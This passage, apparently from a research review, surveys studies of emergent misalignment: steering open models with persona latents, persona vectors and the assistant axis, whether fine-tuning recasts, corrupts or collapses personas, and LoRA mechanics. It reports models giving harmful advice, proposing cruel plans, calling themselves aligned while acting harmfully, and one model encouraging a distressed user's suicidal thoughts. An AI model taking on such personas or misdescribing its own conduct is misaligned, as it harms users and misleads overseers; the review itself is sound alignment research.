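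Neither result completely refutes the hypothesis. OpenAI steered with one latent at a time, so other protective latents might have compensated for the one it turned down. The helpful-only version had still learned to be an assistant. All of these results fit a weaker form of the hypothesis, in which losing the assistant persona makes it easier for a bad one to take over.

### Steering in four open models

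GPT-4o's weights and autoencoder are private. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open-weight models, using public autoencoders. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and separately on good answers from the same field. They then compared the two fine-tuned versions. This is better than comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, because changes that come merely from training on medical text, for example, largely cancel out.

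Between 7% and 27% of the latents changed, depending on the model. Of the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most, the majority had no apparent connection to alignment and concerned things like the layout of a conversation. But in every model, latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, while latents for refusals, empathy, responses to a crisis and the assistant's identity fell. Vetter and colleagues measured the activations on the test prompts, so these changes did not just reflect harmful text in the models' own answers.

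They then read the labels to select 25 to 39 promising latents per model, and steered the aligned models with them. As in the GPT-4o work, they allowed at most 10% of answers to be incoherent. The rates below are based on 30 answers to each of the eight standard questions.

| Model | Highest misalignment rate after fine-tuning | Highest rate from steering with one latent | Latents that caused misalignment |
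|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 62.1% | 9 of 29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 35.0% | 7 of 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 24.6% | 4 of 33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.7% | 16.3% | 5 of 25 |

The latent behind the 62% closely resembles the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o. It activates on attempts to switch an assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. When steered, Gemma 3 called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, though it sometimes added that the plans were hypothetical. These disclaimers suggest the steered model was at least partly playing a role and had not entirely lost its ordinary assistant persona.

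The highest rates are not typical, because they come from the best of many latents at the best of several strengths. The selected latents in Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen averaged only 2–5%, but 50 latents drawn at random from the same pool in each model averaged 0.2% or less. This makes it unlikely that pushing a model in just any direction that fine-tuning had changed would produce coherent misalignment. The labels were a useful guide, although four out of five selected latents still failed.

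Steering could also re-align misaligned models. Subtracting a latent linked to megalomaniac declarations reduced Gemma 2's misalignment rate to about 1% for all three training subjects. Turning suppressed latents back up worked similarly well on the models trained on medical advice. A latent for claims about the assistant's role reduced Llama's rate from 22.9% to 1.7%, and one for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced Gemma 2's from 27.5% to 1.3%. Re-alignment was less reliable in the models trained on security data. Vetter and colleagues did not report whether turning the protective latents down misaligns an aligned model, so the evidence for the asymmetry OpenAI found comes only from GPT-4o.

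In both Gemma 2 and Qwen, the latent that caused the most misalignment when added failed to re-align the misaligned models across all subjects when subtracted. Vetter and colleagues suggest that subtraction works best when the latent matches what is driving that model's misalignment. If so, a latent that can produce villainous answers may not be the one that bad medical advice activates. The fact that adding a latent induces misalignment is therefore weaker evidence about the mechanism than it might appear.

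### Villains in human writing

If these latents represent characters from pretraining, it should be possible to find the kinds of text the models learned them from. The four models' pretraining data is not public, so Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents from the open Dolma 3 collection. They ranked the documents by the average activation of each of 23 latents that had caused misalignment.

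The top-activating documents included fiction and fan pages about dark, manipulative characters, and accounts of coercion and domination, some written by people describing abuse they had suffered. Latents related to sarcasm responded to mockery and cynical criticism on almost any subject, often in blogs and opinion pieces. So some latents seem to represent a villain, while others represent a writing style that harmless people also use.

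Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 documents that most activated one of its latents. That latent became more active in 21 of 23 cases, so the documents evidently affected the intended part of the model. In 8 cases, it rose enough to rank in the model's top 200.

Yet the human-written text did not make the models coherently misaligned. For three of the latents, Vetter and colleagues built cleaner datasets by having a language model write a suitable user request for each document. GPT-4o-mini then removed web clutter while keeping the content, tone and meaning. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a version of Gemma 3 that was incoherent in 32% of its answers. When the models stayed coherent, the rate was below 1%. Training on the raw documents worked even less well, and the models often produced something like a web page instead of an answer.

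The result changed when GPT-4o-mini used each document only as inspiration for a new request and answer. Gemma 3 then reached 10.4% misalignment with less than 10% incoherence. Gemma 2 reached 10.8% when trained on examples derived from documents that had activated *Gemma 3's* latent. Some of the effect came from the format or the machine-written style, since examples inspired by random documents also caused a little misalignment. But at the training settings that produced 10.4% in Gemma 3, those examples produced only 4.0%.

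Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may "bind" an existing persona to the assistant role rather than teach the model a new one. The persona selection model can explain why human-written documents would do this poorly. A careful assistant might well write a vampire's monologue if asked, so a monologue in the training data is little evidence that the assistant itself is a villain. Harmful advice in the assistant's own voice is much stronger evidence. The experiments do not yet establish this explanation, because the synthetic examples differed from the human text in both format and phrasing. Human-written requests and answers with the same content would help separate the effects of format and phrasing.

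The result also makes latent #10 or its counterparts harder to use as a warning of misalignment. Training on a novelist's villains could make such a latent more active without making the model misaligned. The early rise at 5% bad data is still useful, but a developer would need to know how often harmless training produces a similar rise.

Another question is which human writing a model needs to learn a misaligned persona. The jailbreak characters in o3-mini's reasoning are recent inventions, and many stories about hostile AI are not much older. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. Its training data contains nothing about ChatGPT or its jailbreaks and no modern fiction about computers, but it presumably includes plenty about poisoners, swindlers and tyrants. If fine-tuning on bad medical advice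 makes such a model broadly misaligned, then writing about older human villains is enough for a model to learn the persona. Insecure code would be a less suitable test, because a model with no knowledge of hacking is unlikely to associate a security hole with malice.

### Whether a feature is a persona

The evidence so far links certain directions to misaligned behaviour. Calling those directions a persona is a stronger claim, because a persona has many traits that belong together and a direction might control just one.

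Wang and colleagues tested their GPT-4o models on a broader set of prompts, sorted by type of misbehaviour, and found that each training dataset produced a different profile of misalignment. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control or violated privacy, whereas models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Subtly wrong advice led to fewer recommendations of illegal acts and fewer absurd answers than obviously wrong advice.

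The latents also have different effects. Steering GPT-4o towards #10 made it recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while steering towards #31, one of the sarcasm latents, caused factual errors. No fine-tuned model's profile matched that of any single latent. In Gemma 2, an open model, the three strongest latents each produced a different kind of answer to the same question: one declared that everyone should worship the speaker, another laid down rules for how men and women should behave, and the third called for mass mobilization.

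It is hard to explain all of these results with a single villainous persona. A satirist who gives terrible advice expects the reader to recognize that it is terrible, while a poisoner does not. If obviously wrong answers make a model more like the satirist and subtly wrong ones make it more like the poisoner, fine-tuning is selecting among several personas.

But one character can have many features. People can be cruel, sarcastic and dishonest at once, and a persona, understood as a collection of correlated propensities, would naturally involve several latents. Similarly, Owain Evans, who co-wrote the original emergent misalignment paper, told 80,000 Hours in an interview that evil is "complicated" and "multifaceted", yet researchers can turn it up or down as if with a knob.

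Geometry shows how both could be true. Let d₁ and d₂ be two latent directions of length 1, with an angle θ between them. Steering with strength α along d₁ also moves the activations by

α cos θ

along d₂. If cos θ were 0.3, a push of 10 along the toxic direction would also be a push of 3 along the sarcastic one. Wang and colleagues did find that the directions of their main persona latents were significantly more similar to each other than those of random latents, though far from identical. An autoencoder with millions of latents may also divide what the model treats as one thing into several pieces.

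A consistent character should also describe itself in a way that matches its actions. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, note that earlier work found a correlation between harmful behaviour and self-assessment in emergently misaligned models. This is some evidence of a character, since a model that had only learned to give bad advice would be less likely to describe itself differently.

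Overlapping directions and matching self-descriptions make the persona account plausible. The evidence fits a family of related bad characters better than a single one, with the training data affecting which of them the model resembles most. If there were only one, different datasets should activate the same latents in roughly the same proportions, but they do not. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate the latents for sarcasm and satire, subtly wrong advice tended to activate the one for understatement, and insecure code had the most distinctive pattern.

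With enough characters to choose from, this version of the persona account could explain almost any pattern of misbehaviour after the fact. It becomes more informative if the active latents predict what a model will do. Wang and colleagues report one promising example. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had higher activity in #55, the latent for sarcasm in fiction, and also gave more satirical or absurd answers. This comparison used only one training run per dataset, and Wang and colleagues say the relationship between latents and behaviour remains poorly understood. A more direct test would be to subtract #55 from those models. If it represents a separate sarcastic character, the absurd answers should become rarer while the recommendations to break the law continue.

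## Whether the default persona moves or every persona changes

Researchers who study misaligned latents mostly measure them while the model answers as its default persona, the assistant. A toxic latent could become more active in those answers either because a toxic persona has replaced the assistant or because fine-tuning has made every persona more toxic. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations by testing only the assistant.

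### Recasting, corruption and collapse

"Persona shift" can refer to three different changes. In recasting, the model can play the same characters as before, but a worse one now answers when no prompt asks for a role. Marks and colleagues describe this change in the persona selection model. In corruption, every character the model plays becomes worse, including nurses and librarians. In collapse, the model becomes less able to keep its characters consistent and distinct.

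A formula makes the difference between recasting and corruption clearer:

P(bad answer | prompt) = Σᵣ P(r | prompt) × P(bad answer | r, prompt),

where the sum runs over all the characters r that might be speaking. Recasting raises P(r | prompt) for the bad characters. Corruption raises P(bad answer | r, prompt) for all of them. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model has only two characters, a careful assistant who gives bad answers 1% of the time and a villain who gives them 80% of the time. Recasting could produce a misalignment rate of 20% by giving the villain about 24% of the probability, with neither character any different from before. Corruption could produce the same rate by making the assistant itself give bad answers 20% of the time. Collapse fits the formula less neatly, because the formula takes it for granted that there are separate characters to add up.

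A request for a named role largely settles who is speaking, so it should help to tell the three apart.

| Change | No role requested | Asked to play a kind nurse | Asked to play a poisoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recasting | harmful | as kind as before | as harmful as before |
| Corruption | harmful | less kind | at least as harmful as before |
| Collapse | harmful or erratic | erratic, less like a nurse | erratic, less like a poisoner |

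These predictions assume that the requested role fully replaces the default, which it often doesn't. When Lu and colleagues asked models to play roles close to the assistant, such as a lawyer, the models typically still called themselves language models while giving legal advice. If a model keeps playing a recast assistant when asked to be a nurse, its advice as a nurse will get worse too, even though its idea of a nurse hasn't changed. A role prompt can also trigger a misaligned persona, since some appear only when the prompt contains cues from the bad training data. Harmful answers in a nurse's voice are therefore fairly weak evidence of corruption. A nurse who stayed kind while the default assistant recommended crimes would be much better evidence of recasting.

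### How to compute persona vectors and the assistant axis

A persona vector represents a trait or a character as a direction in activation space. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2025, compute a vector for a trait such as evil by comparing two sets of answers. They prompt the model to show the trait in one set and to avoid it in the other, average the activations over each set, and subtract:

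trait vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it.

Lu and colleagues' role vectors are averages of the same kind, taken while the model plays a whole character. For the default persona, they put the same questions to the model with a neutral instruction, such as "Respond as yourself", or with none at all. In symbols, the assistant axis is

a = v(default) − average of v(r) over the fully played roles r.

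Suppose activations have only two dimensions, with the default persona at (6, 1), a ghost at (0, 3) and a pirate at (2, 1). The ghost and pirate average (1, 2), and subtracting that from the default gives the axis (5, −1). An answer counts as more assistant-like the further its activations lie in that direction.

Lu and colleagues could have used the main dimension of variation among the roles as their axis, since it had a cosine above 0.71 with the direction they found by subtraction at the middle layer of all three models. They recommend subtraction because the main dimension might represent something else in another model.

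A role vector mixes who is speaking with what they talk about. For example, a ghost's answers mention graveyards more often than a consultant's, and this affects the average. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* avoids this problem in Qwen2.5-14B by having the model read the same answer twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Since the answer is identical, any difference in its activations must come from the description. The study repeated this in four unrelated subjects, including code and sport, and kept the four main directions of difference in each. These sets overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match and random sets would score below 0.001. So this model appears to represent a reckless speaker in much the same way whatever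 the subject.

The default persona can also move along the axis while the weights stay fixed. In one conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the assistant end turn by turn and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues prevented this by keeping the activations within their normal range on the axis. Because the weights never changed, the model could still produce the same set of characters. Leaving the assistant's usual region can therefore cause serious harm without any corruption or collapse.

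### Persona space before and after fine-tuning

A preliminary project from August 2026 applied these tools to emergent misalignment. The researchers took existing misaligned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with three to five fine-tuned models per family, and computed persona vectors for 48 to 200 roles in each family before and after fine-tuning. They also included two controls, one that was narrowly fine-tuned but stayed aligned and coherent, and one that was incoherent because of a prompt-format mismatch but not misaligned.

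For each role r, they computed the movement

δ(r) = v(r) after fine-tuning − v(r) before,

and measured how far it went along the original assistant axis. They then subtracted the movement of the median role, and called what was left the role's excess. If the median role moved 2 units away from the assistant end and the assistant role moved 5, the assistant's excess would be −3.

The average shift across roles accounted for most of their total squared movement, compared with about 1% for random directions, and no role moved in the opposite direction. The researchers interpret this common shift as a sign of corruption. But the aligned control shifted too, so a common shift seems to be a general result of narrow fine-tuning.

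*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) supports this caution. It measures how activations moved on 50 neutral prompts in 24 fine-tuned versions of the Qwen3-8B base model, each trained to show a different trait. One shared direction made up about half the length of every movement, which alone would give any two movements a cosine of about 0.25. All 276 pairs had positive cosines, between 0.09 and 0.84, even though some of the traits were opposites in behaviour. Some of this drift may come from learning to answer questions at all, since these versions started from a base model and the August project's did not. Still, a cosine of 0.3 between two misaligned models would be poor evidence that they had adopted the same persona.

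Some evidence suggests that the common shift in misaligned models is not entirely generic. In the August project, subtracting it from the activations reduced misalignment across the Qwen family. The researchers also examined steering vectors that make a model misaligned without changing its weights. Those that caused broad misalignment pointed partly along the common shift, while those that caused only narrow misalignment hardly did. However, subtracting the shift did not reduce misalignment in Llama, and the shift tilted towards the direction for an evil role only in the Qwen models. The Gemma model was the only one trained with all its weights free to change, so it is unclear whether its different result came from the model family or the training method.

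Within every family, the misalignment rate was higher in models whose assistant role had moved further from its original position than the other roles had. The default persona, with no role requested, behaved almost identically to the explicitly requested assistant (r = 0.96). This fits OpenAI's finding that the assistant persona latent fell steeply in GPT-4o. The relationship did not depend much on which roles the researchers included. When they recomputed it 1,000 times with a random half of the roles, it kept its sign in 99.9% of the draws.

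That check addresses the choice of roles but not the small number of models. Only the Qwen family had enough models for a meaningful significance test, and none of the correlations with misalignment remained significant after correcting for all the measures the researchers tried. They call their results suggestive rather than conclusive, and warn that their measurements may not be able to distinguish corruption from recasting.

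They also looked at behaviour in the requested roles, which is a more direct test. If corruption were the main cause of emergent misalignment, a model's average misalignment rate across roles should rise with its rate as the default assistant. The two rates were not significantly related. This slightly favours recasting, but with so few models, a real relationship could easily have gone undetected, and the instructions to play a role change the context as well as the character.

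### Role-play and what a model treats as true

If emergent misalignment were only recasting, it should resemble other cases in which a model takes on a character it already knows. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared the two using truth probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. They trained the probes on 800 true and 800 false statements and scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

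Llama 3.3 70B was first fine-tuned to play historical characters such as Darwin, with 300 answers per character. The model took on the requested identity in 98% of its answers. It also asserted things the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an ether. But the probe's score for these claims rose by only 0.05, and the model defended them just 14% of the time when a user challenged them.

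An emergently misaligned version of the same model changed much more. False statements about historical evil, such as denials of atrocities, rose by 0.28, while neutral statements hardly moved. The model defended false claims 56% of the time. Yet only 6% of its answers to 24 open-ended questions were misaligned, so its ordinary behaviour understated the internal change. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly reshapes its view of the world.

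This counts against the simplest form of recasting. Every character a model plays draws on the same knowledge, so a change in what the model treats as true would probably affect the nurse and the librarian too. Sturgeon and colleagues could have tested this by asking the misaligned models to play other roles, but they did not.

The comparison is also imperfect because Darwin's outdated physics is a different sort of falsehood from the denial of an atrocity, and may be easier for a model to keep separate from what it knows. More thorough character training, which included reflections the model wrote in character, raised the truth-probe scores of the historical characters' claims by 0.12, and the model then defended those claims 62% of the time. Part of the contrast may therefore reflect how deeply training instils a character. The amount of training does not explain the contrast, because character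 models trained with the same recipe and as many examples as the misaligned ones still changed less. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that a truth probe may measure how plausible a statement sounds instead of whether the model believes it.

### Persona-model collapse

Costa and Vicente argue that emergent misalignment involves collapse, possibly alongside recasting. Their main evidence comes from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each model rated the 30 scored items from 0 to 5 while playing each of 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. Costa and Vicente repeated every combination ten times, for 30,000 ratings per model. They set the sampling temperature to 0.1, which makes a model pick its most probable answer nearly every time, so a character with a settled opinion should give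 almost the same rating on each attempt.

Let μ(p, q) be the average rating that persona p gives to question q, and σ(p, q) the standard deviation of its ten ratings. Their two measures are

S = average over q of the standard deviation of μ(p, q) across personas,

R = 1 ÷ (average of σ(p, q) over all personas and questions).

Moral susceptibility (S) is high when different characters give different answers, and moral robustness (R) is high when one character keeps giving the same answer.

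Costa and Vicente compared GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 before fine-tuning, after training on insecure code and after training on secure code. Insecure code raised S by 70% on average (range 37% to 112%). It lowered R by 75%, which means a character's repeated answers varied roughly four times as much. Secure code lowered R by 60%, so most of the loss of robustness is a side effect of fine-tuning on code, and only 15 percentage points on average are specific to insecure code.

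Training on secure and insecure code differed more in how far a character's ratings varied than in how often they varied. When a character's ten ratings for a question were not all the same, they usually spanned one point on the scale after secure code, but often two or more after insecure code. In GPT-4o, 109 of the 3,000 combinations of persona and question had ratings at least four points apart after insecure code, compared with 2 after secure code and none before fine-tuning. With gaps that large, the model is hardly playing a consistent character, since it might strongly agree that children should respect authority in one answer and strongly disagree in the next.

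GPT-4o is also the most convincing case because it stayed coherent on ordinary questions, scoring 96 out of 100 after training on insecure code. It made no mistakes on a simple lookup task that used the same answer format, and none of the four models showed a detectable loss on a test of general knowledge. Qwen3's results are harder to interpret because its coherence fell from 99 to 51 after insecure code and to 46 after *secure* code, so the training recipe itself seems to have damaged the model.

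The rise in S fits collapse less naturally than the fall in R does. If a model were losing its ability to tell characters apart, one might expect their answers to become more alike, which would lower S. Costa and Vicente attribute the rise to polarisation. The share of GPT-4o's ratings at 0 or 5 went from 19% before fine-tuning to 73% after insecure code and 48% after secure code. If two characters who used to rate a statement 2 and 3 now rate it 0 and 5, the standard deviation of their answers rises from 0.5 to 2.5, but the ratings have only become more extreme, and the model distinguishes between the characters no better or worse than before. More extreme ratings can also lower S, if nearly every character gives the same one. S is therefore better treated as a sign that something has changed than as a measure of how distinct the characters are.

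The effects also appeared in GPT-4o on a personality questionnaire, where S rose by 88% after insecure code and by only 1% after secure code. Bad advice had much smaller effects. When Costa and Vicente trained two Qwen models on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, S rose by 4–16%, often within the margin of error, and R fell by 38–47%, compared with 26% for good medical advice. The comparison with code is not exact because they trained these models more gently, but advice usually causes more emergent misalignment than code does.

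They exclude a fifth model, DeepSeek-V3.1, because it answered most ordinary questions with code after training on either secure or insecure code. That was probably a fair reason to drop it. But its robustness fell by about 35% in both cases, so in one of the five models they trained on code, insecure code damaged the characters no more than secure code did.

Costa and Vicente also gave the questionnaire to the models without assigning a role. Most of the insecure-code models rated all five moral foundations highly. When the original models played eight toxic characters, such as a vindictive gossip columnist, they rated care and fairness low. Costa and Vicente conclude that selecting a toxic character cannot by itself explain the insecure-code models' answers.

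This argument works only against villain personas that are honest about their values. Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on six bad datasets and asked each resulting model whether it was more like an aligned AI or a misaligned one. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned AI in 96–100% of trials. Models trained on insecure code, or on bad legal or security data, chose the aligned one every time, though they also gave harmful answers. For the insecure-code model, the most harmful of ten answers to each question was harmful 65% of the time. When shown one of its own answers beside an alternative, that model recognised its own 97% of the time if the answer was mild, but only 14% of the time if it was very harmful.

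A model that calls itself aligned would presumably also rate care and fairness highly, however it behaves. High ratings from insecure-code models could therefore come from collapse, from a hypocritical new character, or from fine-tuning that changed the model's conduct but left its self-assessment mostly unchanged. Weckauff and colleagues' preliminary analysis of the activations favours the third explanation, because in every model the direction for harmful behaviour was nearly perpendicular to the direction for self-assessment. Under any of the three explanations, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that all bad datasets select the same new default character.

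### Stable geometry and unstable answers

In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues mapped directions for standard personality traits, for the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and for behaviours such as sycophancy. The arrangement of these directions was highly stable between aligned models and their corrupted versions. If collapse were severe, the relations between characters inside the model should have changed more.

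They then intervened on directions that separate socially good from socially bad traits, including one for evil. Removing these directions raised misalignment rates above 40%, and amplifying them reduced the rates below 3%. Perhaps even the evil direction protects a model because it covers the whole range from kind to cruel, and a model must represent that difference to stay kind. Directions computed from the original model also worked in the corrupted versions without adjustment. This supports Aneja and colleagues' conclusion that harmful fine-tuning does not overwrite the model's representation of personality.

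Their result fits the common shift in the August project well. If every role vector moves by the same amount m, then

(v(r₁) + m) − (v(r₂) + m) = v(r₁) − v(r₂),

and every difference between characters stays exactly as it was. For the same reason, stable geometry cannot decide between recasting and corruption. A change that made all characters equally worse could leave their arrangement untouched, and so could a change in which of them answers by default.

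Stable geometry is also weaker evidence against Costa and Vicente than it appears. A persona vector is an average over many answers, so it removes the variation that robustness measures. Suppose a character used to rate a statement 2 or 3 equally often, and now rates it 0 half the time and 5 the other half. The average is 2.5 in both cases. If activations behave similarly, the persona vector could barely move while the character's answers became much less consistent.

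Costa and Vicente do have evidence from activations, and there the disagreement is more direct. They gave Qwen3 prompts for 1,000 characters, recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, and computed the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the characters really vary along:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Two directions with equal variance give a ratio of 2. With variances of 9 and 1, the ratio is 100 ÷ 82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one of them. A common shift has no effect on this measure, so a fall cannot come from moving every character in the same direction.

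At the last layer, training on insecure code lowered the participation ratio by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than training on secure code did. Averaged across all 94 layers, the difference was only half a percentage point. In the August project, the ratio instead rose in every fine-tuned model, including the controls. The two studies used different models and training data. Costa and Vicente also measured activations at the end of the prompt, while the August project measured them in the answers. Costa and Vicente trained only one Qwen3 model on each kind of code, so chance differences between training runs could explain the gap between insecure and secure code.

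A severe collapse, in which the model no longer has distinct characters, therefore looks unlikely. A milder one is quite plausible, at least after training on insecure code. The model would still represent a nurse and a poisoner as different people, but it would play them crudely and inconsistently. Costa and Vicente saw the clearest change in the last few layers, which are closest to the choice of the next word. Recasting could happen at the same time as a mild collapse, and the greater movement of the assistant role suggests that it does. The evidence for corruption is the weakest of the three, because it relies mostly on a common shift that harmless fine-tuning also produces.

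No one has applied all of these measurements to the same models. That would require having misaligned models and their matched controls play the same set of kind and cruel characters, repeating every question, scoring each character's answers for harm, and recording activations throughout. Costa and Vicente propose fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original questionnaire answers for each character. If the default assistant still became misaligned while the other characters stayed the same, that would show that recasting can happen without collapse.

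## From a change in weights to a change in persona

Narrow fine-tuning changes a model's weights, whether the result is a different default persona or damage to every character the model can play. In the original experiment, the training data was all code, yet the model's answers to questions about dinner guests and quick money also changed. This is partly because a model uses the same weights for every prompt. It is harder to explain why the change carries over to other prompts as malice rather than as a habit of answering in Python.

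### How a LoRA adapter changes every answer

Many of the open-model experiments use LoRA adapters, which change a matrix of weights W by

ΔW = (α/r) B A.

The matrix A turns the layer's input into r numbers, B turns those r numbers into a change in the layer's output, and α is a constant that the developer chooses. Training adjusts only A and B. For an input x, the layer's output becomes, in the notation of *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026),

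Wx + (α/r) B(Ax).

In the standard method, as *AILoRA* (2025) describes it, A starts with random numbers and B with zeros. ΔW is then zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before.

Dividing by r keeps the change from growing with the rank. *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2023) argues that this overcorrects and slows learning at high ranks, and proposes dividing by √r instead. The two main studies discussed below also divide by √r. They set r = 32 and α = 64, which gives a factor of about 11, compared with 2 under the usual formula.

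At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a. Leaving out the fixed scale, an input x shifts the output by

b (a · x).

The adapter adds the list b multiplied by the weighted sum a · x. It therefore adds some multiple of b on every prompt for which a · x is not zero, whether or not the prompt is about code.

A simple example shows how far the effect of narrow training can spread. Suppose x has two numbers. The first is 1 whenever the model is answering a user, and the second is 1 only if the request concerns code. Code prompts are then x = (1, 1), and ordinary prompts are x = (1, 0). The output is a single number, with higher values making the answer more malicious, and b is fixed at 1. Training starts from a = (0, 0), uses only code prompts, and continues until the shift on them is 0.8.

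The slope of a · x with respect to a is x, so every training step on a code prompt changes a by a multiple of (1, 1). The two entries stay equal, and training stops at a = (0.4, 0.4). Code prompts shift by 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, as intended. Ordinary prompts shift by 0.4, although the training data contained none of them.

There is also a narrow solution, a = (0, 0.8), which still shifts code prompts by 0.8 but does not shift ordinary prompts. Training reaches the broad solution instead because both fit the data equally well and the broad one is closer to the starting point (a distance of about 0.57 against 0.8).

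A similar choice seems to exist in real models. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that a model can learn to give bad advice on only one subject if training includes a penalty for changing its predictions. Without the penalty, fine-tuning led to the general solution, which was more stable and had a lower loss (the measure of error that training reduces).

The illustration also makes it less surprising that a very small adapter can have broad effects. In *emergent misalignment on a budget*, a single-layer adapter was enough to cause emergent misalignment, though every such adapter also made the model less coherent.

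The effect also depends on what b represents, which the two numbers don't measure. If b represented "leave a database query open to attack", adding it while the model answered a question about marriage would do little or produce stray code. To make the model malicious on every subject, training has to produce a b that influences later layers whatever the subject, such as a representation of a reckless speaker.

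### Inference or side effects

Mohammed Suhail Nadaf tested this idea on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* and compared two explanations for why the effect is broad.

In the inference explanation, as in the persona selection model, bad answers are evidence about their author. Training on them revises the model's representation of that author, which the model uses on every subject. In the accumulation explanation, training shifts the model along whatever directions help with the narrow task. Some of those directions also happen to affect unrelated behaviour, so broad misalignment accumulates as a side effect.

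Nadaf expected the explanations to differ on whether the link between the narrow task and broad misalignment exists before training, and whether misalignment still forms when the model can't use a particular set of directions. They should also differ on what happens when a fixed amount of bad data covers more subjects.

### Finding the subspace before fine-tuning

The persona subspace comes from comparing the model's activations when it reads the same answer twice, once with the writer described as reckless and once as cautious. The model wrote each answer under a neutral instruction, so neither description influenced the text.

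Nadaf used 12 requests in each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sport and code) and recorded the activations at 24 middle layers, which gave 288 differences per subject. The measure of overlap is the average squared cosine of the angles between two subjects' subspaces. It averaged 0.51 across the six pairs, about what two subspaces at 45 degrees to each other would give. The lowest pair, medicine and code, scored 0.48. Code matters most here because the original experiment used it, and it shares the structure almost as fully as the other subjects do.

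The persona subspaces might only reflect writing style, since a reckless writer can sound different from a cautious one. To test this, Nadaf extracted style subspaces in the same way, from contrasts such as formal against casual. These overlapped even more across subjects, at 0.80, which is unsurprising because formal prose looks much the same in medicine and in code. But only about 18% of the shared persona subspace lay inside the shared style subspace, so the persona directions capture some style but mostly something else.

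Nadaf did all of this before any fine-tuning and saved the directions to disk so that later results couldn't influence them. This is an advantage because directions extracted by comparing a misaligned model with the original might describe only what the fine-tuning created.

The origin of the subspace is less clear. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had already been through post-training, which may have built or sharpened the persona directions. Their average cosine with the model's assistant direction was 0.57. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) offers some evidence for an earlier origin. In the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, a classifier using a similar direction ranked a misaligned answer above an aligned one about 89% of the time. But recent pretraining data includes text written by AI assistants, so the direction need not come from human writing.

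### The first training step

If the link to broad misalignment exists before training, the very first step of fine-tuning should already push the model that way. Judged answers can't reveal this, because the untouched model gives no misaligned answers at all and one step would barely change that. Nadaf instead measured a margin for each question,

M = log P(misaligned answer) − log P(aligned answer),

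using a fixed pair of answers of similar length. None of the pairs came from the insecure-code fine-tunes under test. If a change in the weights makes the misaligned answer relatively more probable, M rises.

With the training algorithm in this experiment, the first step moves every weight by almost the same amount, up or down, whichever reduces the training loss. Write u for this list of +1s and −1s. The expected effect on the margin is then

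R = ∇M · u,

where ∇M lists how fast M rises with each weight. In a model with two weights, suppose M rises by 3 per unit of the first and by 2 per unit of the second. If the step raises the first weight and lowers the second, R is 3 − 2 = 1, and the step favours the misaligned answer.

Nadaf computed R for the insecure-code data and for the educational version, in which the user gives a legitimate reason for wanting the same code. The insecure version pushed harder towards misaligned answers on 69% of the 75 questions. Since the code is identical, the difference must come from the framing, as the inference explanation predicts.

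But the gap is small, about 7% of a push that both versions share, and that shared push has nothing to do with bad intent. A first step on ordinary, harmless chat raised the margin more than a first step on insecure code did, and so did a step on insecure code whose answers no longer matched their prompts. Almost any training on real text seems to make the misaligned answers relatively more probable at first, and Nadaf could not identify the reason.

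The first-step measurements predicted which questions would move most during a full run of 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. These correlations give only limited support to the inference explanation, because some questions are easier to move than others, and measurements from one dataset predicted movement under the other nearly as well. The total weight changes of three finished misaligned models also pointed five to seven times less strongly towards a higher margin than a single step on insecure code did, so whatever makes those models misaligned develops later or less directly.

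The gap did not appear in the judged answers. On the original eight questions, misalignment rates were 1.8–5.2% for the models trained on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% for those trained on the educational version. The ordering that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o is absent here, and possibly reversed. With rates this low, the judge may be unable to detect a real difference. Even so, the evidence that intent matters in this model is only a small difference in log-probabilities.

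### Removing the subspace during training

The removal experiment has a much larger effect. Nadaf fine-tuned the model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice while deleting the persona directions from its activations at three of its 48 layers. At each of those layers, the activations h became

h − QQᵀh,

where the columns of Q are the persona directions for that layer. If h were (3, 5, 2) and the only persona direction were the first axis, the result would be (0, 5, 2). The deletion applied to every token throughout training and stopped before testing, so the test measured what the weights had learned without access to those directions.

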